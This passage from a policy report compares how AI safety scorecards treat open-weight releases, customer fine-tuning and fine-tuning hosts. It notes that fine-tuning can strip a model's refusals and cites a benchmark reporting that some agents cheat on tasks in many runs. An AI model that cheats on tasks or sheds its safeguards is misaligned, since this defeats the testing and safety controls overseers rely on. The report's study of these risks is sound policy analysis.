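Reviewers choose their own weights, so the true figure could be higher or lower. If the panel gives the indicator a share *w* of the domain grade, a change of *g* grade points changes the overall score by *w* × *g* / 6. If the indicator makes up a third of the domain grade, moving from F to A would add 0.22 to the overall score. The same move would lift OpenAI (2.28) above Anthropic (2.66) only if the indicator made up more than 57% of the domain grade, and reviewers are unlikely to give it that much weight.

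The published comments suggest that protection against fine-tuning had little effect on the grades. The summary of the July 2026 Current Harms grades covers benchmark results, deaths and self-harm that families blame on chatbots, sexualized images and military contracts. It does not mention fine-tuning or the release of model weights. In 2024, however, Meta's open weights were among the main criticisms in the same domain.

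The grades themselves point the same way.

| Company | Frontier weights, July 2026 | Current Harms, July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Private | B | C- | C |
| Google DeepMind | Private | C+ | C | C |
| Alibaba Cloud | Private | Not rated | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | Released | D | D | C- |
| Meta | Private | D+ | D+ | D- |
| DeepSeek | Released | D- | D+ | D- |
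| xAI | Private | D+ | F | F |
| Mistral | Released | Not rated | Not rated | F |

xAI kept its frontier weights private and got an F. Reviewers cited the mass generation of sexual images, including images of minors, by its model Grok. Z.ai released its frontier weights and got a C-, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud, which did not. Meta's fine-tuning entry improved between July 2025 and July 2026, yet its Current Harms grade fell from D+ to D-. Reviewers were concerned about children's safety on its products, over which a jury had ordered it to pay $375 million. None of the four benchmark indicators had results for Muse Spark, so reviewers had only five indicators to go on for Meta, and even then the better fine-tuning entry did not prevent the fall.

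The six companies with private weights averaged about 1.5 grade points, and the three that released theirs averaged about 0.8. This gap is weak evidence about the fine-tuning indicator, because there are so few companies and the leading ones with private weights also did well on the benchmarks.

Z.ai's C- shows a limitation of those benchmarks. Its GLM 5.1 scored 0.94 on AIR-Bench, a Stanford-hosted test of whether models refuse requests that break regulations or company policies. That was the highest average of any company, just above OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but it describes the model as Z.ai published it. Llama-2 also refused almost everything in Qi and colleagues' tests until they fine-tuned it. Only one of the domain's nine indicators, the one on fine-tuning, concerns whether good results on such tests would hold after further training. A reviewer who gives it little weight is rating a version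 of the model that users are free to change.

Mistral, which finished last, has complained that the index penalizes open-source work. In a statement to Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it argued that businesses using its models decide how to fine-tune and deploy them and can build in the safety controls they need. This is true, and it helps a hospital or bank with its own requirements. But the same freedom lets other users remove safety controls, which Mistral's argument does not address.

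The fine-tuning indicator does not explain Mistral's position either. Under equal weights, raising its grade on that indicator from F to A would lift its overall score from 0.33 to about 0.40, still below DeepSeek's 0.47. Mistral also had the worst average on all four benchmark indicators and received an F in five of the six domains. Its complaint is stronger as a criticism of the panel. Axios noted that several reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI, and because the weights are not fixed, a reviewer who strongly opposes open releases can mark them down. There is little sign in the published grades that this happened in 2026.

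### Where open weights help a company's grade

Elsewhere in the index, releasing weights counts in a company's favor. The User Privacy indicator, also in Current Harms, covers whether a company trains on its users' conversations by default and whether people can run its frontier model privately on their own machines. Private use is possible only if the company releases the weights or makes a special arrangement, so DeepSeek and Z.ai get a "Yes" for releasing their weights, which counts against them on fine-tuning.

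The entries on Meta are inconsistent. The fine-tuning sheet lists Muse Spark's weights as protected, but the privacy sheet appears to give Meta a "Yes" for frontier weights that people can host themselves. The "Yes" looks like a leftover from when Llama was Meta's best model.

The Existential Safety domain, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems, has an indicator called "Supporting External Safety Research". Companies get credit for mentoring and funding researchers and for giving them deep access to models. The July 2026 definition gives "fine-tuning rights on frontier AI systems" as an example of deep access. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral get credit for their open weights, and DeepSeek gets more for releasing copies of its models from partway through training.

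In the July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute also counted hosted fine-tuning as a form of access for researchers. It listed OpenAI's public service for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and the training rewards the better ones. Under the fine-tuning indicator, the same edition treated that service as a risk that needed mitigations. The 2026 entry no longer mentions the service and instead describes the deep access that OpenAI gives to trusted outside assessors.

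The institute still gives credit for open weights in 2026, but applies it unevenly. Alibaba Cloud gets credit for its Qwen models, even though it keeps its frontier model private. Google and OpenAI have also released smaller models, but their entries do not count them. The xAI entry lists no deep access, although the company's Grok 1 weights are public and were counted as access a year earlier.

Equal weights show how far these credits could offset the fine-tuning indicator.

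| Indicator | Part that concerns open weights | Share of overall score | Effect of releasing frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning | All | 1/54 | Lowers the grade |
| User Privacy | Half | 1/108 | Raises the grade |
| Supporting External Safety Research | A third | 1/72 | Raises the grade |

The two credits together are worth 5/216 of the overall score, and the fine-tuning indicator is worth 4/216. A reviewer who followed this arithmetic would slightly reward a company for releasing its best model, even with no tamper-resistant safeguards. The research credit is worth more because Existential Safety has only four indicators, so each carries more weight than one in Current Harms.

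In practice the reviewers did not work this way. All four companies that got credit for open weights received an F in Existential Safety, where reviewers found little evidence of a credible strategy. But the arithmetic is still an answer to part of Mistral's complaint, since the index's design does not clearly favor closed models.

One decision can also reasonably help on some indicators and hurt on others. Open weights let a clinic keep patient records on its own computers and let researchers study a model closely, but they also let a malicious user remove the model's refusals. The institute gives reviewers no guidance on how to weigh these effects against each other and publishes only the combined grade, so a company could not find out from the index whether better fine-tuning safeguards would have improved its score.

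## AI Lab Watch and other scorecards

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024 and ran it alone, without funding or institutional backing. It scored companies on individual criteria, whereas the AI Safety Index publishes grades only for whole domains. It also assigned a weight to each criterion and category, so readers could work out how much each one counted toward the result. Stein-Perlman was concerned with catastrophe, above all the possibility that a future AI system escapes human control, and fine-tuning by customers was at most a minor part of his scorecard.

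### The first version and the dispute over open weights

The first criterion in the 2024 scorecard's deployment category was that a company should keep its most powerful models private or offer them through an API, where the weights stay on the company's machines. Failing that, the company should at least name a risk-assessment result that would make it stop releasing weights. Other criteria covered specific safeguards, including customer identity checks and enforcement against misuse.

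The scorecard therefore had criteria corresponding to two of the six points where a provider can act on fine-tuning, namely checking customers and closing accounts. Readers discussed the deployment criteria in some detail after the launch, but nobody mentioned screening training files or testing tuned models.

Readers argued about open weights instead. One complained that the "deployment" category sounded like it covered output filters but in effect penalized labs for releasing weights. The reader thought releasing weights was not clearly bad at the time. If that was the purpose, the label should have made it clear.

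A second reader, who had given Stein-Perlman feedback before the launch, first thought this was wrong, then decided it was a bug in the scorecard. The first criterion let a company release weights if it had a good policy for deciding when to stop. But nobody can consistently check customers' identities or enforce usage rules once anyone can download a model, so the same company would lose points on the later criteria whatever it did. The reader added that these measures were not worthwhile for the models of the day, which posed little risk, and that releasing a model like Meta's Llama 3 70B was probably good. The proposed fix was to give credit to any company with a credible plan to introduce the safeguards once its models became dangerous.

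Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed, but he thought this did not matter for the time being because correcting them would not change any company's score. He accepted that a company should also be able to meet a criterion on customer checks if it was prepared to introduce them at some reasonable level of risk, and he admitted that parts of his site contradicted this by saying that the criteria required private weights.

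The objection is right about the scoring. A company that has decided, on good evidence, that a model is safe to release should not lose points for failing to police the people who download it. The objection is weaker as a defense of open release in general, because being unable to check anyone after a download is a real loss of control, however Stein-Perlman wrote his criteria. Whether that loss matters depends on what the model can do. A threshold would account for this, but the second reader conceded that it would also let a company collect points by promising to act later. That reader thought promises about the security of model weights should earn no points.

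### The 2025 rewrite

In 2025, Stein-Perlman replaced the scorecard with one written from scratch, which rated seven companies in seven categories. The table gives its scores as of July 2025 for two companies that kept their best models private and two that released theirs.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 32% | 1% | 0% |
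| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 37% | 28% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | | 27% | 17% | 5% | 1% |

Google DeepMind scored 21% overall, and xAI and Microsoft 3% each.

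None of the seven category descriptions mentions fine-tuning, customer checks or the release of weights, though all three would fit most naturally under misuse prevention. Under that category, companies should prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse "for deployments via API" once their models could enable catastrophic harm. This is close to what the critics of the first version wanted, since it rewards preparation and applies only to models above a certain level of danger.

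Hosted fine-tuning fits the wording because customers access the model through the provider's machines. A company that screened training files for material on biological weapons could reasonably claim credit. But the threshold would exclude most of the fine-tuning that companies sell, because the models on offer tend to be small or old, such as Claude 3 Haiku, and are the least likely to enable a catastrophe. It would also exclude fraud, harassment and most of the other harms in Qi and colleagues' tests.

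Because the category is limited to APIs, it also has nothing to measure when a company offers its models only as downloads. Meta and DeepSeek both scored zero, but so did xAI, which kept its frontier weights private, so a zero was not a penalty for open release itself.

A developer that intends to keep publishing its best models can earn little for preventing misuse through an API or for protecting model weights from theft, and these two categories make up 24% of the score. In practice, companies earned few of those points. The two categories contributed about 1.8 points to Anthropic's total of 27, about 1.1 to Google DeepMind's and 0.6 to OpenAI's. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and Meta therefore came almost entirely from other categories, chiefly risk assessment and safety research.

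Open weights may even have raised Meta's score slightly. Nearly four of Meta's five points came from the research category, which covers "deep model access" for outside researchers, mentoring, and published work. It is unclear from the category descriptions how many of those points came from Llama's weights and how many from Meta's papers.

Stein-Perlman did not place much trust in his own numbers. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), his announcement of the rewrite, he wrote that he did not "feel great" about them and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. Readers asked why it then displayed so many numbers, and one called it silly to base a score on guesswork. He replied that the numbers were informative and much better than any existing substitute. On the site, he described the weights and many of the scores as largely judgment calls. His defense is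 fair for a guide to the evidence, which is how he meant the site, but such scores are a poor basis for drawing conclusions from a difference of one or two points, which is about the largest difference the misuse category ever produced.

The scorecard is now out of date. In September 2025 Stein-Perlman announced that he had stopped maintaining it and might resume it or hand it to someone else. The last scores for misuse prevention were 14% for Anthropic and 9% for OpenAI, slightly higher than in July. After he stopped, Meta decided to keep the weights of Muse Spark private, so the scores don't reflect that decision.

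### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, grades something narrower: the safety frameworks in which companies set out how they will identify and contain catastrophic risks. A dozen companies have published one since a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores 12 of these frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third with 24%, and the paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

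The rating's criteria mention fine-tuning only as something the developer or an attacker does, and none covers fine-tuning by a customer. The shares below are calculated from the published weights.

| Criterion | Role of fine-tuning | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching attackers' methods in capability tests | Testers may fine-tune the model to find out the most an attacker could get from it | 1.5% |
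| Allowing for later enhancements | Fine-tuning is one way a model could become more capable after its tests | 0.75% |
| Proof that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | In the paper's example, the developer uses fine-tuning to teach the model to refuse | 1.75% |

The first of these comes closest to addressing modified models. A developer earns credit for testing a version that it has fine-tuned for a dangerous task, or one without refusal training, in case an attacker obtains the weights. OpenAI's framework scored 90% on this criterion, Anthropic's and Microsoft's scored 75%, and five companies' frameworks scored zero. The test is useful before an open release because it shows what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. But it does nothing to reduce the danger, and a company could earn full marks and then sell fine-tuning of the same model without checking any training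 files.

The rating could reward fine-tuning safeguards in one other place, the "deployment measures" criteria, which cover protections against misuse and make up about 4.4% of the score. A company that committed to screening training files or testing tuned models might score higher there. No company scored above 40% on these criteria. Stelling and colleagues found that none had made a firm, measurable promise about how well its safeguards would work, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. A comparable promise for fine-tuning would be a maximum harmfulness rate after training on a fixed set of harmful examples. Qi and colleagues showed how to measure this rate in 2023.

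The evidence SaferAI accepts matters as much as its criteria. Its earlier ratings, which it introduced in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* and graded out of five, drew on everything a company had published. The newer ratings use only the companies' frameworks. This is sensible because a framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did once, and because a wider search favors companies that publish a lot. But under the newer ratings, OpenAI could not get credit for the tests of tuned models described in its developer guide unless it also wrote them into its framework.

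A commitment in a framework carries legal weight that one in a developer guide lacks. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. If SaferAI added a criterion on fine-tuning, companies would have a reason to move their fine-tuning safeguards into their frameworks, which the state can enforce.

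These ratings also give companies credit for promises they may not keep. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests.

Stelling and colleagues treat open weights very differently from AI Lab Watch. They gave Meta, which was still releasing the weights of its best models, 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and note that AI Lab Watch gave the two companies 5% and 20% respectively. They attribute Meta's better score to its more explicit commitments on modeling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's framework relies more on wording that leaves the company discretion.

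Meta also scored 75% for stating how tightly it would contain a model at each level of danger. At the critical level, its framework limits access to a small number of experts. The second reader of the first AI Lab Watch wanted this kind of threshold rewarded, and SaferAI rewards it. But Meta's framework scored only 10% on the measures that would keep such a model secure.

SaferAI scores only companies that have published a framework, so it leaves out the developers best known for open weights. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Z.ai had not published one, and of the four only Mistral and Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments. A company without a framework therefore avoids the low score that a poor framework would bring.

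### Ratings based on tests

Two scorecards released in December 2026 do not depend on what companies publish. Gray Swan, a security startup, writes its own tests, runs new models through them and reports every result. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models, and the company keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

Two of the benchmarks measure safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons. The testers try to talk a model out of its refusals, in a single message or over a conversation, and the score is the chance that one attempt succeeds. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological ones. Another benchmark measures how often a model cheats when working as an agent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this benchmark uses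 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

These tests measure how a model behaves as its developer released it. They attack its safeguards through prompts, and the tracker's overview of its benchmarks and risk areas lists nothing on fine-tuning services. The results describe what every user will encounter if the model is closed and nobody outside the developer can tune it, but for an open-weight model they describe only an unmodified copy, as do the benchmarks in the AI Safety Index.

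Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the other new rating on December 1. It measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It uses four public evaluations and one the company developed itself, which tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. A developer that released a model with excellent refusals but no protection against tampering could do very well on this index.

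### The instruments compared

How a rating treats open weights depends mostly on what it rewards. Stanford's index rewards disclosure, so releasing weights earns a point. Ratings that reward control over misuse tend to count a release against the company, though the AI Safety Index also gives some credit for it. A release doesn't affect test-based ratings, since the same model gets the same result either way.

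| Instrument | Indicator on customers' fine-tuning | Evidence it accepts | Effect of releasing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | None | Companies' own reports and public documents | Raises the score by one point in 100 |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | One of 37 | Public documents, benchmark results and a company survey | Lowers the fine-tuning entry; helps on privacy and research access |
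| AI Lab Watch, 2024 | None that readers discussed | Stein-Perlman's judgment of what companies do | Lowers the deployment score |
| AI Lab Watch, 2025 | None in the category descriptions | Public information, as judged by Stein-Perlman | Puts most of the misuse category (12%) out of reach; may help on research access |
| SaferAI's ratings, by Stelling and colleagues | None | Published safety frameworks only | No direct effect; a stated limit on release earns credit |
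| Tracker by Gray Swan | None | Its own tests of released models | No direct effect |
| Safety index by Artificial Analysis | None | Four public evaluations and one of its own | No direct effect |

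## Why fine-tuning hosts are left out, and the case for leaving them out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the AI Safety Index, AI Lab Watch and SaferAI's ratings all leave out Together AI, and none of them covers a company because of its fine-tuning service. Amazon, Google and Alibaba run such services but are rated because they also develop models. The omission follows from how the raters choose companies. There is a reasonable case for it, though nobody seems to have argued for it directly.

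### How the raters choose companies

Stanford's index has always chosen among developers. For the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the team looked for established companies that had built the most influential models, that it could follow over time, and that differed from one another in release strategy, type of model and market position. Britain's competition regulator had counted 160 models from more than 50 organizations, but a few developers controlled most of the market, so the team chose ten.

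For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers and scored 13. Seven agreed to write their own reports, and the team added six it considered important: xAI and Anthropic as developers at the technical frontier, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney to represent image models, and Mistral to represent Europe. The team excluded organizations that are not companies and companies that had not released a model in 2025. The second rule excludes a company that only fine-tunes other developers' models, unless the team counts a customer's tuned model as a release.

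The other ten did not take part. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Stability AI did not respond, and 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. One company said it does not view itself as an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency is not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. Wan and colleagues do not name the tenth company or disclose which company gave which reason.

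A fine-tuning host could give the first answer with more justification than any company on that list. The second answer is harder to accept. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more disclosure because they take on some of a model's risks. A host's customers take on such risks too.

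To choose companies for its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute started from the April 11, 2026 ranking on Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. It also considers companies that once had a top model and still invest heavily in new ones, and it wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek was outside the top ten in April, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment. A fine-tuning host cannot qualify through the leaderboard, which ranks models and credits Llama to Meta no matter who runs it. The institute plans to add regions and companies "as the frontier landscape evolves", which suggests it will add more developers rather than other kinds of company.

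SaferAI rates companies that have published a safety framework. A host could write one, so this is the only rule a host could satisfy without training a model. AI Lab Watch covered seven leading developers. Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis test models, so they don't select companies.

### Stated and unstated reasons

Neither Stanford nor the Future of Life Institute mentions hosts in its selection rules. The closest to a stated reason is in the 2023 edition of Stanford's index, which gives advice to "deployers", a group that includes cloud providers. The team wrote that deployers cannot increase transparency alone because they are "not the party responsible for building a foundation model". It wanted them to assess the risks of offering a model they know little about, negotiate contracts that require developers to disclose more, and share usage statistics. This advice has hosts put pressure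 on developers without coming under scrutiny themselves.

The reason is sound for questions about how a model was built, because Together AI cannot disclose what Alibaba trained Qwen on. But it does not hold for questions about a host's own service, since only the host knows whether it screens the files customers upload.

Any other reasons have to be inferred from how the ratings are designed. Most of Stanford's indicators make sense only for a company that built its own model, and so do the benchmarks and safety frameworks in the AI Safety Index. Both teams may also have set out to study developers and never considered rating hosts.

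### Companies with both roles

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share models and datasets, and it also trains models. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) counts 77 small models from one of its research teams alone. The 2023 index scored the company on BLOOMZ, a model from BigScience, a year-long research collaboration that Hugging Face started and led. The index describes the company "as host of BigScience", meaning that Hugging Face hosted the project, not that the index judged it as a host of models.

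Hugging Face came second of the ten companies, behind Meta. For the indicators on how a model reaches its users, the team assessed the company's Model Hub platform only as the channel for BLOOMZ, and not for the other developers' models it hosts.

The next edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), scored Hugging Face jointly with the software company ServiceNow and their BigCode project for the model StarCoder. The group came first with 85 points. The 2023 team had called Hugging Face "an enduring target over time", but the 2025 edition did not score it, even though it is a major host.

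In 2023 the index scored Meta on Llama 2 and treated Microsoft's Azure cloud as the distribution channel, because Microsoft was Meta's preferred partner. Microsoft's practices as a host could therefore affect Meta's score, but Microsoft had no score of its own. In 2024 the index rated Microsoft as a developer, on its model Phi-2, and in 2025 Microsoft declined to take part.

Whether a transparency index considers a company can depend on how the company is classified. Partnership on AI cites Databricks as an example of a service provider that supports companies adapting models. Bommasani and colleagues contacted it as one of 19 developers, and it did not submit a report.

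The large cloud companies sell access to other developers' models alongside their own.

| Company | Stanford's index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Other developers' models on its cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Scored on Nova Premier | Not graded | Bedrock, including fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku |
| Google | Scored on Gemini 2.5 | Graded as Google DeepMind | Model Garden |
| Alibaba | Scored on Qwen 3 | Graded as Alibaba Cloud | Model Studio |
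| Microsoft | Declined | Not graded | Azure, including fine-tuning of GPT-4o |

Alibaba is the oddest case. The AI Safety Index grades its cloud business by name, but the index's fine-tuning entry for Alibaba covers only the release of Qwen weights.

When Stanford asked how Amazon manages new versions of its model, Amazon replied that it does not publish this for the Nova models, but that Bedrock, its hosting service, assigns every model a stage in its life cycle. Stanford did not award the point. This was correct under the rules, since the question was about Nova, but a customer who has tuned someone else's model on Bedrock might care more about the answer Amazon gave. Readers could easily take Amazon's 39 points as a rating of the whole company, when they reflect almost nothing about how Amazon treats the other models it hosts.

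### Release as the decisive act

Nobody has published a case against rating fine-tuning hosts in particular, so anyone making it has to borrow from related debates, chiefly the one about open weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open-weight models apart. The most relevant one here is that "open release of model weights is irreversible".

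For ratings, this implies that the company that published the weights made the choice that matters, and that hosts operate in the situation that choice created. A rater who accepts this will focus on the release decision, as Stein-Perlman did in the first version of AI Lab Watch. Kapoor and colleagues were not writing about ratings, but several of them, including Percy Liang, a co-founder of Together AI, also created Stanford's index.

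The best reply comes from the same paper. It distinguishes three places where people run open models, which are their own hardware, general cloud computing, and dedicated hosting platforms such as Together AI and Amazon Bedrock. The developer sees nothing by default in any of the three, but dedicated hosts know which models their customers are using, so developers may be able to work with them on monitoring. The paper makes this point about running models, and it is stronger for hosted fine-tuning, where the host also holds the training file. The host still controls what happens on its own machines after the developer has irreversibly released the model.

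Other researchers are less hopeful about this. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a documentation template for open models that assumes no central control or monitoring of access. It treats Bedrock and Google's Model Garden, like Hugging Face, as repositories to which the template could apply. The assumption is right for someone who downloads the files, but wrong for a customer whose model Amazon trains and runs.

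There is also precedent for dividing the responsibility. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that developers are responsible for creating models, while distribution platforms are "principally responsible for their accessibility". Its evidence comes from a search of two model-sharing sites, Civitai and Hugging Face, for terms associated with sexual deepfakes. The search found more than 29,000 models, but many may be harmless because the terms included words as common as "realistic". A fine-tuning host does not publish a catalog of altered models, but it makes altering them accessible to people who could not otherwise do it.

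### Customers who can train elsewhere

If a host refuses a job, the customer can download the same weights and train them on rented machines, or find a less careful host. On this argument, rating hosts on their safeguards would reward them for turning away people who then run the same job elsewhere.

The case for leaving hosts out depends on marginal risk, the risk something adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues developed a framework for judging the marginal risk of releasing model weights, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes its six steps. The framework is easy to apply to hosts, though it was not designed for them.

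| Step in the framework | Applied to a fine-tuning host |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A customer uploads harmful examples to remove an open model's refusals |
| Find the existing risk | The customer trains a downloaded copy, or uses an altered one that someone else has published |
| Find the existing defenses | Protections outside the model, such as spam filters or controls on dangerous materials |
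| Show the added risk | How many more people succeed, or succeed sooner, because the host exists |
| Judge how hard it is to defend against | Fairly easy for the host, which sees the file and runs the training |
| State the uncertainties | The size of the model, and the customer's skill and budget |

The argument depends on its fourth step, which probably holds for some models and not others. Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Qi and colleagues retrained with little effort, runs on modest hardware, so a host adds little for anyone with some technical skill. Training gpt-oss-120b takes much more hardware and the expertise to use it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that expertise and the cost of computing remain barriers even when the weights are public, and customers pay hosts to remove those barriers.

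There is little evidence on marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. More than two years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools. Under the framework, an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and available. Supporters of leaving hosts out could apply this reasoning to a host's service, but they would need a comparison of that service with existing alternatives, which nobody seems to have made. A separate factual question is how many refused customers would go to the trouble of training elsewhere.

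The argument also applies only to customers who want to remove safeguards. An honest customer whose model loses some refusals by accident, as Llama-2 did in Qi and colleagues' experiment, has no reason to leave a host that checks for this and may welcome the warning.

A customer who leaves a host may still depend on an intermediary. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes Hugging Face as close to an "obligatory passage point" for open models, because it combines storage, file conversion and the tools that load models onto people's computers. But this is a weak reply, because a customer only has to download the weights once.

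### The freedom to change a model

Kapoor and colleagues also say that open models let more people decide what a model may do, whereas the developer of a closed model decides alone. They mention researchers who used models without safety filters to simulate human behavior, including toxic speech, which most closed models would suppress. If raters marked hosts down for training models that refuse less, hosts would have a reason to impose similar limits on all customers, who would lose part of what makes open models worth using. The 2023 index also warned policymakers that requiring comprehensive monitoring of how people use open models could reduce transparency.

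This is a good objection to a crude rating, such as one that gives a host credit for every job it refuses. A better rating could reward a host for explaining its rules, or for making exceptions for researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

The objection also conflicts with the claim that refused customers can simply train elsewhere. If that is easy, a host's refusal does the researcher little harm. If it is hard, the host's safeguards will also stop some people with bad intentions. Critics of rating hosts can make either argument about a particular model, but each weakens the other.

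### The missing flagship model

A host has no flagship model, so it would struggle to earn most of the 64 points in Stanford's 2025 index that concern how a developer built and released its model. It would probably also do badly on the AI Safety Index, which has whole domains on tests for dangerous capabilities, safety frameworks and plans for controlling future systems. Ranking Together AI alongside Meta would show readers only what they already know, that Together AI does not build frontier models.

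Some indicators would apply to hosts with little change. In Stanford's index, these include the indicators on usage policy enforcement, data retention, misuse reporting, and the precision at which a company runs a model. In the AI Safety Index, five of the nine Current Harms indicators do not depend on benchmarks. The one on fine-tuning arguably fits a host better than it fits Anthropic, since the institute had to cite Amazon for evidence about Anthropic's model.

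Raters also rewrite their indicators when the industry changes, as Wan and colleagues did with more than half of theirs in 2025. Hosts' lack of a flagship model is therefore a strong reason to keep them out of the developers' rankings, but not to leave them unrated, because a separate rating of services would avoid the problem.

### Raters' limited time

The strongest reason for leaving hosts out is that rating companies takes a lot of work. The 2025 edition of Stanford's index took a year. After the first round of scoring, companies clarified or corrected their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators each. In 2024 the team began asking companies to write their own reports, partly to reduce this work, and 14 did. Only seven did in 2025, so the team had to do more of the research itself, which took weeks. Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone and eventually stopped.

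Every six months, the Future of Life Institute compiles evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, a total of 333 entries. Its fine-tuning entries already contain wrong links and omissions, and adding companies could lead to more mistakes. Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and Baidu were missing from Stanford's 2025 index, and a team with room for one more company could reasonably choose any of them before Together AI.

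Technology is reducing this cost, which partly answers the objection. The AI agent that Wan and colleagues used found information that people had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found on 4 to 16. It did best on the use of a model after release, which is also where most of the evidence about a host would be. People still had to check its results because it returned irrelevant material.

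Rating a host would also take far fewer indicators than rating a developer. Scoring ten hosts on ten indicators each would take 100 decisions, as many as adding one developer to Stanford's index, though the team would have to correspond with ten companies instead of one.

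## The case for rating fine-tuning hosts

Nobody prominent seems to have called for an index to rate fine-tuning hosts. Partnership on AI comes closest. It wants companies that host open models to consider publishing transparency reports, but it does not propose that anyone score them. The case for including hosts therefore relies on arguments from other debates, as does the case against. The two main arguments for inclusion are that hosts sell a service that the best-known closed-model vendor is giving up, and that once a developer has released a model's weights, a host may be the last company able to stop a harmful training run.

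### OpenAI closes its service

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, and OpenAI's notice to developers confirms this and gives the dates.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never run fine-tuning can no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create jobs |
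| January 6, 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer create jobs |
| January 14, 2027 | OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, including tuned versions |

Customers can keep using a tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model, which leaves little time for the four models in the last row. A company that tunes GPT-4.1 mini on the last permitted day will have about a week to use the result, unless it can arrange dedicated capacity, which OpenAI says may be possible in some cases.

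The notice covers "self-serve" fine-tuning, so OpenAI may still train models for large customers under private contracts. It gives no reason for the closure. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer who received the company's email guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. Tessl, a software company, suggests that better models have reduced the need for fine-tuning, but notes that in 2025 OpenAI was still recommending it to businesses as the "tailored option". None of these accounts suggests that safety was the reason.

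The closure leaves the AI Safety Index with fewer hosted fine-tuning services to grade. Of those on its July 2026 sheet, only Google's and Amazon's will still accept new jobs after January 6, if the companies keep them running.

### Who offers fine-tuning now

If Tessl is right and demand is disappearing, there is little point in rating anyone. The hosts of open-weight models have been expanding, however.

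Thinking Machines Lab launched its training service, Tinker, in October 2025 with a waiting list. It opened the service to everybody in December 2025 (Thinking Machines Lab, *Tinker*). According to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the service started with 14 models from the Qwen and Llama families and has since added more than 20, several of them on the day their developers released them. The models range from 4 billion to a trillion parameters. According to Fortune (2026), the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates uses Tinker to improve models on financial tasks.

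Together AI added several large models to its fine-tuning service in 2026, including Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and a version of Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion parameters. The company's *Together Post-Training* announced a service in which customers write the training program and Together AI supplies the machines.

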